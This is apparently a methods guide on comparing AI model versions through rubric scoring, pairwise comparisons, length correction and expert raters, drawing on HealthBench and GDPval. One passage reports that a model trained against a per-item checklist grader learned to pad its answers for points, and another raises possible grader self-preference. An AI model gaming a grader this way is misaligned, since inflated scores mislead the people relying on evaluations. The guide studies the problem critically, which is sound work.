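Checklists need a process for settling disagreements, because otherwise one doctor's preference can become the standard for everyone. In the warfarin example, if a doctor made the urgent-care warning worth 2 points instead of 8, the same answer's score would rise from 15% to 21%.

GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional when it ran in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals, and 48.1 on its own. The model is the same in both cases, so the 10.9-point gap must come from the product around it or from chance. Physicians who wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

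The physicians' score of 43.7 is the percentage of available points they kept after penalties, not the percentage of their answers that were good. A doctor writing for a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows and lose points for each omission. But OpenAI chose conversations that its models handled badly, which probably lowered GPT-5.4's score more than the physicians'. That choice also favours later OpenAI versions over the ones whose failures guided it, for the reasons given in the previous section.

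A version comparison needs the same grader for both versions, because a change of grader can move the score by more than many new releases do. HealthBench Professional uses GPT-5.4 as its grader, so GPT-5.4 judged its own answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested a system of cooperating agents that runs on Google's Gemini models. It scored 62.7 when GPT-5.4 graded it and 65.9 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Graders may favour the style of their own model family, or Gemini may be more lenient with every system, and a test of one system can't show which explanation is right.

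Cruz and Rey-Blanco also found that 115 of the 525 conversations contain a follow-up message from the user, such as a request to put an earlier answer into a table. A standard testing program passed only the last message to the system. When they passed the whole conversation, the same system scored 5.0 points higher with one grader and 6.3 points higher with another. The rubrics are written for a system that has seen every message, so researchers need to check that it has.

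### Physicians' ratings of GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes a comparison in which people applied the criteria themselves. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote answers to representative health conversations. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from successive models on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI had released to free users in May, above both the physicians and the older models on every criterion. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* identifies GPT-4o as the older model and gives GPT-5.5 Instant's highest result as 89.9%, on instruction following.

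OpenAI's text doesn't explain what the percentage measures, which a hospital would want to know. It could be the share of responses that the physicians judged good enough, in which case about one in ten failed. If it is instead an average rating converted to a 100-point scale, every response might have been slightly imperfect and none a failure.

The physicians also recorded specific failures, a partial use of the error-marking method. GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed warning signs, ignored the local health system or failed to ask for information it needed. Reporting these failures separately is sensible, because in an average of five criteria a high communication score can offset a missed warning sign that could still harm the patient.

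### What the points on a scale mean

An *anchor* describes what a point on a scale means. The anchors on Georgiou's scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", describe how much the rater agrees, so two linguists who noticed the same factual slip in a research introduction could reasonably choose 2 and 4 for accuracy, if one focused on the slip and the other on the rest of the text, which was sound.

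Anchors that describe the text leave less room for this. For accuracy they might be:

- 5: no factual errors;
- 4: small errors that would not mislead the reader;
- 3: an error that a specialist would have to correct before using the text;
- 2: errors that undermine the main point;
- 1: errors that make the text unusable or dangerous.

GPT-5's lead of 1.57 points on accuracy in the research task would then reflect a difference in errors. On the scale that Georgiou used, it means that linguists agreed more strongly that GPT-5's text was accurate. Subtracting each rater's two scores removes harshness, as in the first section's example, but raters can still differ in how much of the scale they use. A rater who uses only 3 and 4 can report a difference between two texts as 1 point, while a rater who uses the whole scale reports the same difference as 4 points.

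Each anchor should also describe a single quality. If a 5 means "accurate and well organised", raters have no suitable score for a text that is accurate but badly organised.

### Overlapping criteria and the halo effect

Georgiou's ethics task was about attitudes to languages. A text could lose marks on five of the six criteria for a single sentence that belittled the speakers of a language: bias avoidance, respectfulness, fairness, harm minimization and ethical awareness. GPT-5 led on those five by 0.71 to 0.93 points and trailed by 0.07 on the sixth, transparency.

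GPT-5's lead averages 0.67 points over all six criteria and 0.82 over the five other than transparency. If we combine those five into one criterion and give transparency equal weight, the lead falls to 0.37 (own calculations). Neither weighting is the correct one, but a researcher who writes five criteria about roughly the same quality has chosen the first, possibly without noticing.

Scores can also correlate because of the *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences the score on every criterion. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after he found that army officers' ratings of their men on supposedly separate qualities, such as physique, intelligence and character, were too similar to be believable.

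The mistake about the Greek alphabet in GPT-4's research introduction gave the linguists a good reason to mark it down for accuracy. GPT-5 also led on originality, evidence use, and clarity and structure, by 0.79 to 1.07 points. Its introduction may have been better in all these ways, or the mistake may have created a halo effect, lowering the linguists' opinion of the rest of GPT-4's text. The average scores would look the same in both cases. The lesson plans offer some evidence against a strong halo effect. The same linguists preferred GPT-5's plan on five criteria but GPT-4's on the sixth, clarity and practicality, so they can't have been scoring only their overall impression of each plan.

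Researchers can reduce the halo effect by having raters score all the texts on one criterion before moving to the next, or by giving different criteria to different raters. They can also check the ratings against a measure that doesn't depend on raters' impressions. For example, someone who never scores style could count the factual errors in each text, and comparing those counts with the accuracy ratings would show whether the ratings measure accuracy.

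### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Studies often report *Cronbach's alpha* as evidence that a rubric is reliable. Alpha measures how strongly the criteria move together across the rated texts. If there are k criteria with equally spread scores, and the average correlation between pairs of criteria is r, then

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

A correlation of 0 means that scores on two criteria have no linear relationship, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Researchers conventionally treat an alpha above about 0.7 as acceptable.

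Alpha can rise when a rubric gets worse. With six criteria and an average correlation of 0.5, alpha is 0.86. If a halo effect raises the average correlation to 0.8, alpha rises to 0.96. Adding a reworded copy of each criterion instead would raise alpha to 0.92 even if the average correlation stayed at 0.5, and near-duplicates would normally raise the correlation too. These alpha values are our own calculations from invented inputs.

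In an extreme case, raters ignore the facts and score all six criteria by how fluent the text is. Every correlation between the criteria is then 1, and so is alpha, but the accuracy scores contain no information about accuracy. Conversely, the warfarin checklist could have a low alpha and still list exactly what a patient needs to know, because an answer that warns against ibuprofen needn't also mention urgent care.

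Alpha can't show that criteria measure the right thing. A better test would be to insert known errors into some texts and see whether the accuracy scores fall while the clarity scores stay the same. A high alpha also doesn't mean that different raters agree, because measuring agreement requires a separate statistic.

### When the longer answer scores higher

A longer answer has more room for the things that a checklist rewards. It also takes longer to read, and can bury the one instruction that matters. Heo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, provide a case where both seem to have happened. They gave Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT further medical training and compared the model before and after on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, with GPT-5-mini as grader. These are the results without extended reasoning:

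| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 21.4 | 45.8 |
| Accuracy | 34.9 | 44.0 |
| Communication quality | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| Overall score | 23.0 | 41.9 |
| Average answer length (characters, approximate) | 2,600 | 4,100 |

(I calculated the first length from the reported scores.) The overall score nearly doubled because the gains in content far outweighed the loss in communication. A doctor looking into a rare drug interaction would probably agree with the overall score, but a frightened patient who has to find the words "go to hospital" on the second screen might not.

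Researchers have to decide whom the answers are for before they see the scores, because there is no formula for determining which reader is right. They can then score usability as its own criterion, with an anchor such as "the reader can find the next step within ten seconds", and report it separately from completeness so that the effect of length isn't hidden in the other scores. Length also distorts error counts. A raw count penalizes long answers, which have more places to go wrong, while a count per hundred words rewards padding.

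Heo and colleagues also found that training a model against a checklist can make its answers much longer. They trained a model to write answers that a grader would score highly, and tried two ways of scoring. In the first, the grader judged every criterion separately and added up the points. In the second, it read the whole rubric and gave a single score. By the end of training, the model with separate scoring wrote answers about twice as long as the other model's. It scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 50.5 for the other model, but after a correction for length the scores were 3.8 and 31.9. Heo and colleagues suggest that a grader giving one overall score stops rewarding further criteria once the answer is good enough, while a checklist gives points for every remaining item. They compared only one pair of training runs here, but the difference is large. Companies use rubrics when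 they develop models, so a new version that scores higher than the last may be better at medicine or only better at meeting checklist items.

### Correcting scores for length

OpenAI now corrects HealthBench scores for answer length, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how much the score rose with longer answers. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. For every 500 characters above that, the correction subtracts 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

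The correction can reverse a comparison. The last row below comes from that system card and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026):

| Versions | Test | Average length (characters) | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | HealthBench | 2,904 to 4,222 | 63.1 to 64.2 | 57.7 to 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | HealthBench | 2,313 to 1,764 | 58.4 to 55.6 | 56.5 to 57.0 |
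| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Professional | 3,818 to 3,228 | 57.2 to 64.1 | 51.8 to 60.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant | Professional | 2,285 to 2,775 | 33.8 to 40.7 | 32.9 to 38.4 |

On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 in one column and clearly lower in the other. The pattern is reversed for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, which leads the older model only in the column where GPT-5.1 trails. The two comparisons on HealthBench Professional are more convincing because the newer version leads in both columns. OpenAI considers HealthBench Professional more informative for its newest models and thinks that noise will soon hide further progress on the original test.

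In April, OpenAI reported a score of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Professional. The later system card gives 48.1 as the model's corrected score and 51.9 as its uncorrected score, so the scores of 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians and 43.7 for physicians are presumably corrected too.

A correction for length can also remove part of a real improvement. Suppose a newer version's answers are 100 words longer on average and score 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale. Suppose too that, among answers by the same version, 100 extra words go with an extra 0.3 points. A regression that includes word count will then put the version effect at

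0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points

(The numbers are invented.) If the extra words are padding that happens to impress raters, 0.5 is the better estimate. But if they explain when to seek urgent care, patients benefit from the full 0.8, and the regression has removed part of a real improvement. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it accounts only for the number of words. The 0.5 estimates only how the versions would compare if their answers were equally long.

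How much this matters depends on how many words the improvement takes. "Go to hospital now if the headache is sudden or severe" would earn 8 of the 20 points on the warfarin checklist, or 40 percentage points. OpenAI's correction for HealthBench Professional would deduct less than 0.2 of a point for its roughly 55 characters (own calculation). A careful comparison of four treatments would lose far more, even if the reader had asked for it.

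*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians with a system built on GPT-5.1 that could look up guidelines. Its design would also suit a comparison of two versions of a model. Six senior diabetes clinicians answered 144 questions about 12 patients' glucose readings, and the system answered the same questions. Three clinicians then rated each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria: clinical accuracy, guideline adherence, actionability, personalization, communication clarity and empathy.

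The system averaged 4.37 and the clinicians 3.58. The mixed-effects model, which allowed for differences between raters and between cases, estimated the gap at 0.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87). The system led most on empathy, by 1.06 points, and actionability, by 0.99. If the overall score is a plain average of the six criteria, the system's lead on the other four averaged about 0.66 points (own calculation). The preprint *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) notes that the system's instructions covered empathy and safety. This makes its lead on empathy less surprising, because telling one side about a criterion tends to raise its score on that criterion.

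The system's answers were also longer, so Guo and colleagues added word count to their analysis. They found no sign that length explained the overall difference, which is fairly good evidence that the raters weren't simply rewarding length. Where longer answers tend to score higher, adjusting for length usually removes credit for useful content as well as padding, so it is a hard test of the system's lead. If the lead had disappeared, the result would have been ambiguous, because the extra words might have made the answers better.

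The adjustment needs some long answers by clinicians and some short ones by the system. Without that overlap, the regression extrapolates how clinicians would have scored at lengths they never wrote. Researchers comparing two versions can avoid most of this extrapolation by running each task twice, once with the versions' usual settings and once with the same word limit for both. The first run shows what users will get by default, and the second shows how much of the difference remains when neither version can score higher by writing more.

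## Scoring answers singly or choosing between two

In *single scoring*, a rater gives each output its own score, as the experts did in Georgiou's study. In a pairwise comparison, the rater only picks the better of two outputs or declares a tie. Single scores measure how good a version's answers are, while pairwise comparisons measure how often raters prefer them to another version's. A version can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other.

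### When averages and preferences disagree

Suppose version A's answers always score 3 out of 5, while version B's score 2 on 60% of tasks and 5 on the other 40%. B has the higher mean, because 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2. But if a rater compares the answers task by task and always picks the one with the higher score, A wins 60% of the time. (The scores are invented.)

The mean takes margins into account, so B's 2-point wins count for more than its 1-point losses. It estimates the quality a user can expect per task. The pairwise result ignores the margins and shows which version will probably do better on the next task. An accountant who has to rewrite any answer that scores below 3 would be better off with A. A copywriter who keeps only excellent slogans would do better with B, because A never writes an excellent one.

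Georgiou's means don't show how many experts preferred each text. GPT-5's lead of 0.79 points on alignment with learning objectives amounts to 11 points in total across 14 linguists. Eleven linguists may have scored GPT-5's plan 1 point higher while three scored the plans equally, but the mean would be the same if five had scored GPT-5's plan 4 points higher and nine had scored GPT-4's plan 1 point higher (own calculations). The second case is unlikely, but reporting how many experts scored each text higher would rule it out.

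### What an average rating assumes

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, question whether average ratings show which system people prefer. They draw on utility theory, the branch of economics that studies choices between uncertain outcomes. A language model resembles a lottery because a prompt can produce any of many answers. Ranking models by average rating treats each rating as an amount of benefit and assumes that people prefer the lottery with the higher expected benefit.

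This can fail because a five-point scale puts answers in order, but the steps between the points may not be equally valuable. B's lead over A would vanish if going from 3 to 5 were worth only one and a half times as much as going from 2 to 3, rather than twice as much.

Rounding can even reverse a preference. Suppose a rater privately judges quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5, then rounds up to a whole number. Version X's answers are all worth 2.1, so they score 3. Half of version Y's are worth 2.0 and half are worth 2.9, so they score 2 and 3. Y's answers are better on average, at 2.45 against 2.1, but their mean score is lower, at 2.5 against 3. (These numbers are invented too.)

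Rounding of this kind can't reverse a gap of 1 point or more. The gap was under 1 point on 17 of Georgiou's 29 criteria (own count), but a reversal is unlikely even there, because the 14 linguists would have had to set their cutoffs between scores in much the same places.

Raters also use different parts of the scale, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest showing everyone the same examples of a perfect and a worthless answer. This works for translation but not for stories, because good stories differ too much from each other.

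In pairwise comparisons, a version can win most pairs and still be the one people would refuse to use, because it occasionally fails catastrophically. Averaging scores doesn't solve this, since even a fatal error can't score below 1. This is another reason to count serious failures separately.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that raters read several outputs from each system and then state the percentage chance that one system is the better writer. They tested this with 90 crowdworkers, who read stories by a person and by four sizes of GPT-3. The researchers expected readers to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer the person to the smallest model, and to see no difference between the person and the largest. The percentages matched all five expectations, while ordinary ratings matched only two. These counts use a 10% significance threshold. At the usual 5%, the percentages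 would match four expectations and the ratings three (own count), so this is weaker evidence against ratings than it first appears.

In their test with image generators, raters who had seen only one image from each system were surprisingly sure which system was better, perhaps because they didn't imagine how much each system's images varied. The paper recommends showing at least four examples per system, but Georgiou's experts saw only one text per version.

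The two methods often give similar results. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recount, a leading machine translation competition ranked systems by people's choices until 2016. Its organisers then tried scores from 0 to 100, which put the systems in much the same order. The methods are most likely to disagree when two versions are close in quality, or when one is much more erratic than the other.

### Win rates and ties

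The *win rate* is the share of comparisons that a version wins, but researchers count ties in different ways. Suppose the newer version wins 50 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 30. The last column shows the win rate for two equally good versions that tie 20 times and win 40 times each.

| Treatment of ties | Newer version's score | Score if the versions were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Count wins only | 50% | 40% |
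| Count wins and ties | 70% | 60% |
| Count a tie as half a win | 60% | 50% |
| Leave ties out | 62.5% | 50% |

(The counts are invented, and the percentages are own calculations.)

With the two middle treatments, the same judgements can give a headline score of 70% or 60%. A version can also score above 50% on wins plus ties while losing more often than it wins. For example, 35 wins, 20 ties and 45 losses would give 55%. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, reports both a win rate and a figure for wins plus ties, so readers need to know which one they are looking at.

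The win rate is usually easiest to interpret when a tie counts as half a win, because 50% then means that neither version is ahead. In the example, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 51% to 69%, if all 100 judgements are independent (own calculation). Researchers can forbid ties, but raters who see no difference must then guess, which adds noise.

### The Bradley–Terry model

When a study compares more than two versions, researchers often summarise the results with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each version i a strength s_i, and the chance that i beats j is

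P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

Only the difference between strengths matters, so researchers can set one of them to zero. Suppose the middle of three versions beats the oldest 60% of the time. With the oldest at 0, the middle version's strength is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the newest beats the middle one 70% of the time, its strength is higher by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which makes 1.25. The model then predicts that the newest version beats the oldest with probability exp(1.25) / (exp(1.25) + 1), or about 78%, even if no rater ever compared them. (The win rates in this subsection are invented, and the results are own calculations.)

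That prediction depends on quality being a single scale, which it may not be. Suppose we add a version C to versions A and B from the earlier example, and C scores 4 on 55% of tasks and 1 on the rest. A beats B 60% of the time. If B's good tasks are unrelated to C's, B beats C 67% of the time. From these results, the model predicts that A beats C about 75% of the time. In fact C beats A 55% of the time. A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, so no set of strengths can describe all three results. Comparing at least some of the outer pairs directly, such as A and C, would reveal this.

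Ties enter the model as a third outcome. A common extension makes the chances of a win, a loss and a tie proportional to

exp(s_i), exp(s_j) and ν × exp((s_i + s_j)/2)

where ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how common ties are. The tie term is largest relative to the others when the versions are equally strong. The counts of 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses give a difference in strength of ln(50/30) = 0.51 and a ν of 0.52. Counting each tie as half a win would give a smaller difference, 0.41.

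Raters may tend to favour whichever answer they read first. To measure this bias, researchers can add a constant δ to the first answer's strength and estimate it with the model's other parameters. If two versions are equally good but the first answer wins 55% of the time, δ is 0.20. A researcher who always showed the newer version first would mistake this bias for a small improvement. Showing each version first in half the comparisons largely cancels it.

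Repeated judgements by one rater aren't independent. Choosing between two answers removes the effect of a rater's harshness but not of their taste, so a lawyer who dislikes bullet points may vote every time against the version that uses them. If five raters each judge 20 pairs, and judgements by the same rater correlate at 0.1, the 100 judgements contain about as much information as 34 independent ones. Researchers can allow for this by adding a random slope to s_i − s_j, a term that lets the version effect differ between raters. Tasks need a similar term if each one appears in several comparisons.

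### How GDPval works

GDPval is probably the best-known use of pairwise comparison by experts. It covers 44 well-paid, mostly computer-based occupations, which Patwardhan and colleagues chose from nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a finished deliverable such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. The graded subset has 220 tasks, five per occupation, and their deliverables took an average of almost seven hours to produce.

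Experts in the same occupation as the professional compared each model's outputs with the professional's deliverable, making nine comparisons per task, and explained their choices in writing. The comparisons were blind, although a model's style could reveal which work was its own.

GDPval measures agreement between two graders as

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the professional's. A win and a tie therefore count as half an agreement. This is the measure behind the 71% agreement between experts and the automated grader's 66% agreement with them. Two people tossing coins would score 50% on it, so the automated grader's margin over coin-tossing was about three quarters of the experts' (own calculation).

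The grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts on the output of capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models often favour their own output. OpenAI would most want the grader to judge this output when comparing new versions. The grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which needed the internet.

OpenAI's models improved roughly in line with their release dates:

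| Model | Win rate against professionals | Speed of "try the model, then fix it" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times |

The last column uses the win rate to estimate how the model would affect a professional's working time. It assumes that the professional spends 109 minutes checking the model's work, and redoes the whole task in 404 minutes if that work is worse. Ignoring the model's running time, a model has to win more than 109/404, or 27%, of comparisons to save any time (own calculation). GPT-4o fell short of that, so using it would have slowed people down.

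The news site CoinGeek gives a slightly different figure for GPT-5, 38.8%, which it labels as the share of wins *or ties*. A share that includes ties can't be lower than the win rate, so either one of the labels is wrong or the two figures come from different sets of results.

Work that loses a GDPval comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated about 29% of the outputs bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. In another 23% of ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. In the remaining 48% or so, the work was acceptable but weaker (own calculation). The employer's calculation above therefore understates the models' value, because many of the losing outputs didn't need to be redone. But it also leaves out the cost of a catastrophic error that nobody notices.

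The win rate also depends on presentation. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and over half the PDFs it generated contained stray black squares. Prompting it to check its files removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was 3.8 points (own calculation), so researchers who changed the prompt between versions could easily mistake the prompt's effect for an improvement in the model.

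### GDPval's more recent results

On a 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues report that the top model won or tied about 74% of expert comparisons, up from 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original paper.

OpenAI published higher scores in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), but the table doesn't identify the graders, so it isn't clear that they were experts. It lists 84.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, below the standard GPT-5.5. Differences this small may be due to chance. If OpenAI used the same 220 tasks, the standard error of each score could be as large as 2.4 points (own calculation).

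OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reports results from a variant called GDPval-AA v2, again without naming the graders in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rating of 1,748 and GPT-5.5 has 1,494. These are *Elo ratings*, as used in chess, which work like Bradley–Terry strengths on a different scale. A gap of 400 points usually means odds of 10 to 1, so this 254-point gap would mean that GPT-5.6 Sol beats GPT-5.5 about 81% of the time (own calculation). That 81% isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 84.9%, because the first is a win rate against GPT-5.5 and the second is a score against human professionals. The evaluation tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, include no GDPval result.

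OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares gains on GDPval with business customers' use of its models. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of the most capable models faster. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69 (own calculation), which is compatible with no relationship. The result therefore gives little reason to think that win rates predict what customers will find useful.

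### Comparing versions directly or against a human baseline

GDPval compares each version's output with a professional's work. Researchers could instead show experts the old and new versions' outputs side by side to find out whether the new version is better.

If there are only two versions, comparing them directly takes less work than scoring each against professionals' deliverables. At GDPval's rate of nine comparisons per task, it takes 1,980 comparisons instead of 3,960. The professionals also spent about 1,480 hours producing their deliverables, worth about $79,000 at median wages (own calculations from the reported averages).

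Comparing each version with a fixed baseline saves more work as more versions appear. Testing five versions against the baseline takes five sets of comparisons, while comparing every pair takes ten. Each new version needs only one more set, and researchers don't need access to the old versions, which companies often withdraw. But the earlier scores remain comparable only if later experts judge by the same standards. The win rate could change just because a new panel cares more about formatting.

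A baseline also gives only indirect evidence about which version is better. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that GPT-5 would win about 82% of direct comparisons with GPT-4o, based on their results against the baseline (39.0% and 12.5%). It predicts that GPT-5.5 would win only about 53% against GPT-5.4, based on 84.9% and 83.0%, if we treat ties as wins (own calculations). Experts might have had a much clearer preference if they had seen those two versions' outputs side by side.

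The problem gets worse once the baseline nearly always loses. Suppose the old version loses 11 of 220 comparisons with professionals and the new one loses 4. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that the new version would beat the old one 74% of the time. If the new version had lost 7 instead, the prediction would be 62%. Three judgements out of 220 have moved the answer by 12 points, while in a direct comparison they would move the win rate by only 1.4. If both versions win every time, the baseline can't separate them at all. (The counts are invented, and the predictions are own calculations.)

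A human baseline can become obsolete quickly. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), a study by the data company Mercor, 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% accuracy on simplified accounting tasks. GPT-4o had scored close to zero on the same tasks, o3 passed the accountants in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. By October 2026 several models were at or near 100%. These were single scores, which have a ceiling. Two versions that both get everything right receive the same score, even if one explains its work far better.

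Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the professionals' work as the baseline with the output of stronger and stronger models, so that the test can keep measuring improvement. The win rate would then no longer show how a version compares with a professional, and win rates from before and after each change of baseline would not be directly comparable. Researchers can link the two sets of results by testing several versions against both baselines, on the same tasks and with the same experts. Some of those versions should still lose fairly often to the old baseline, because a version that always beats it gives no information about the gap between the two baselines.

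## Expert raters: selection, blinding and agreement

GDPval's professionals and Georgiou's linguists were well qualified for the tasks they judged, but a qualification covers only some of the criteria on a rubric. A doctor can tell from experience that a dose is dangerous, but has to search for the article cited to support it to know whether the article exists, because an invented reference with a plausible title looks real.

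### What a rater needs to know

Georgiou's accuracy criterion for the research task was "Facts, citations, and interpretations are correct." A linguist who works on Greek would notice GPT-4's mistake about the Greek alphabet while reading, but would have to look up the citations. Georgiou mentions minor citation problems in GPT-5's text but doesn't say whether the raters looked anything up. If they didn't, GPT-5's lead of 1.57 points reflects only the errors a linguist would notice while reading. It would be better to split the criterion in two, so that the linguists judge facts and interpretations while a research assistant records whether each reference exists and supports the claim beside it.

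Yasser, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, had a similar problem. Three surgeons, each with at least 15 years' experience, scored five models' answers about anaplastic thyroid cancer, a rare and very aggressive disease. An accurate answer had to be free of invented facts, fabricated citations and claims that contradicted the guidelines. The surgeons worked with the text of three international guidelines, which made it easy to catch contradictions, but they couldn't use that text to check whether a clinical trial it didn't mention was real.

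Raters should also be able to abstain when they lack the expertise to judge an answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) gave ten physicians this option. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Without the option, the physicians would have had to guess in those cases, and their guesses would have looked like expert ratings.

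For some criteria, the best raters are people without professional credentials. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) consulted five civil-society organisations, then paid 15 chatbot users in India to write health questions and rate the answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. A native Kannada speaker can judge better than a foreign specialist whether advice makes sense in a Kannada-speaking household. The same people also rated accuracy, but those scores deserve less trust because the lay participants in the first section rated inaccurate medical answers highly.

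A job title doesn't show that someone will apply the rubric carefully. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years' experience and a strong professional record, then put candidates through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Researchers with a smaller budget could give candidates a few texts with known errors and see who finds them.

### Training and calibration

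In a *calibration session*, raters practise by scoring sample outputs and comparing their scores with each other's or with scores the researchers set beforehand. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used five practice questions, with example answers covering every point on the scale from 1 to 5.

Expert raters can practise together and still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute session to review the scales, discuss the anchors and compare practice ratings. The psychiatrists then scored 360 AI answers about mental health on eight criteria, and agreed poorly on all eight. Clinicians using *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. They had also calibrated, but the test's developers had cut down the questions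 in the rubric and arranged them as a flow chart. It seems likely that a narrower rubric helps more than practice does, but these two studies can't prove it because they used different material and measures.

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, chose not to calibrate their 15 counselling experts, who scored simulated sessions on criteria from an established coding manual. Coders in earlier studies had trained for 39 to 40 hours to apply these criteria, yet reached only fair agreement on some of them. Kiuchi and colleagues wanted the separate opinions of several professionals, and doubted that other researchers could keep assembling a specially trained team.

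Calibration also teaches raters the trainer's preferences. If every practice answer with a score of 5 has headings and bullet points, raters may learn to reward whichever version uses more of them. Practice answers should therefore come from both versions in equal numbers, or from neither.

### Who scores what, and in which order

Raters differ in harshness, so each rater should score both versions' outputs for the same task. In Jafari's study, one psychiatrist gave the answers an average of 3.82 for how clearly they stated the AI's limits, and another gave the same answers an average of 2.13. If the lenient psychiatrist had scored only a new version and the strict one only the old, the new version would have appeared 1.69 points better even if the two versions were equally good. That gap is larger than GPT-5's lead on accuracy in Georgiou's research task. Kiuchi and colleagues avoided this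 problem by having each expert rate all three sessions with the same simulated client.

Not every expert has to rate every answer, though. Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians rate the answers to a core of 200 questions, which shows how well the panel agrees. They gave each of the other 3,600 questions to two of nine physicians, and the tenth stepped in when those two disagreed on any answer. The panel produced about 53,000 ratings, compared with 190,000 if everyone had rated every answer (own calculations).

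Fatigue and contrast with the previous text can also affect scores. In *Response drift*, each participant rated 620 answers, which took about 60 hours. The researchers arranged the answers in a *Latin square*, a schedule that puts each condition in each position equally often, so that no model always came last. With two versions, this means that half the raters read the older version's text first. Georgiou randomised the order instead. If the software did this separately for each of the 14 linguists, there was about an 18% chance that at least ten would see the texts in the same order (own calculation). A balanced schedule would have assigned seven linguists to each order.

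### Blinding and its leaks

*Blinding* means hiding from raters which version wrote each text. Raters can still know that every text came from a model, as Georgiou's raters and the psychiatrists in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) did. Distrust of AI might lower all the scores, but there is no obvious reason it would lower one version's scores more than the other's.

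Removing a model's name doesn't always hide which model produced an output. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left style and content alone. Yasser and colleagues also removed formatting that could identify a model. Removing formatting makes blinding more reliable, but if the layout is part of what users get, the raters no longer judge the whole product.

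Study procedures can also weaken blinding. The participants in *Response drift* had themselves collected the ten models' answers before rating them, so some may have remembered which model wrote which answer. In the counselling study, the experts saw the labels Moon, Star and Sun, each of which referred to the same kind of AI counsellor throughout, so an expert who liked Star's first two sessions might have expected to like the third. Using new labels for every task would prevent this.

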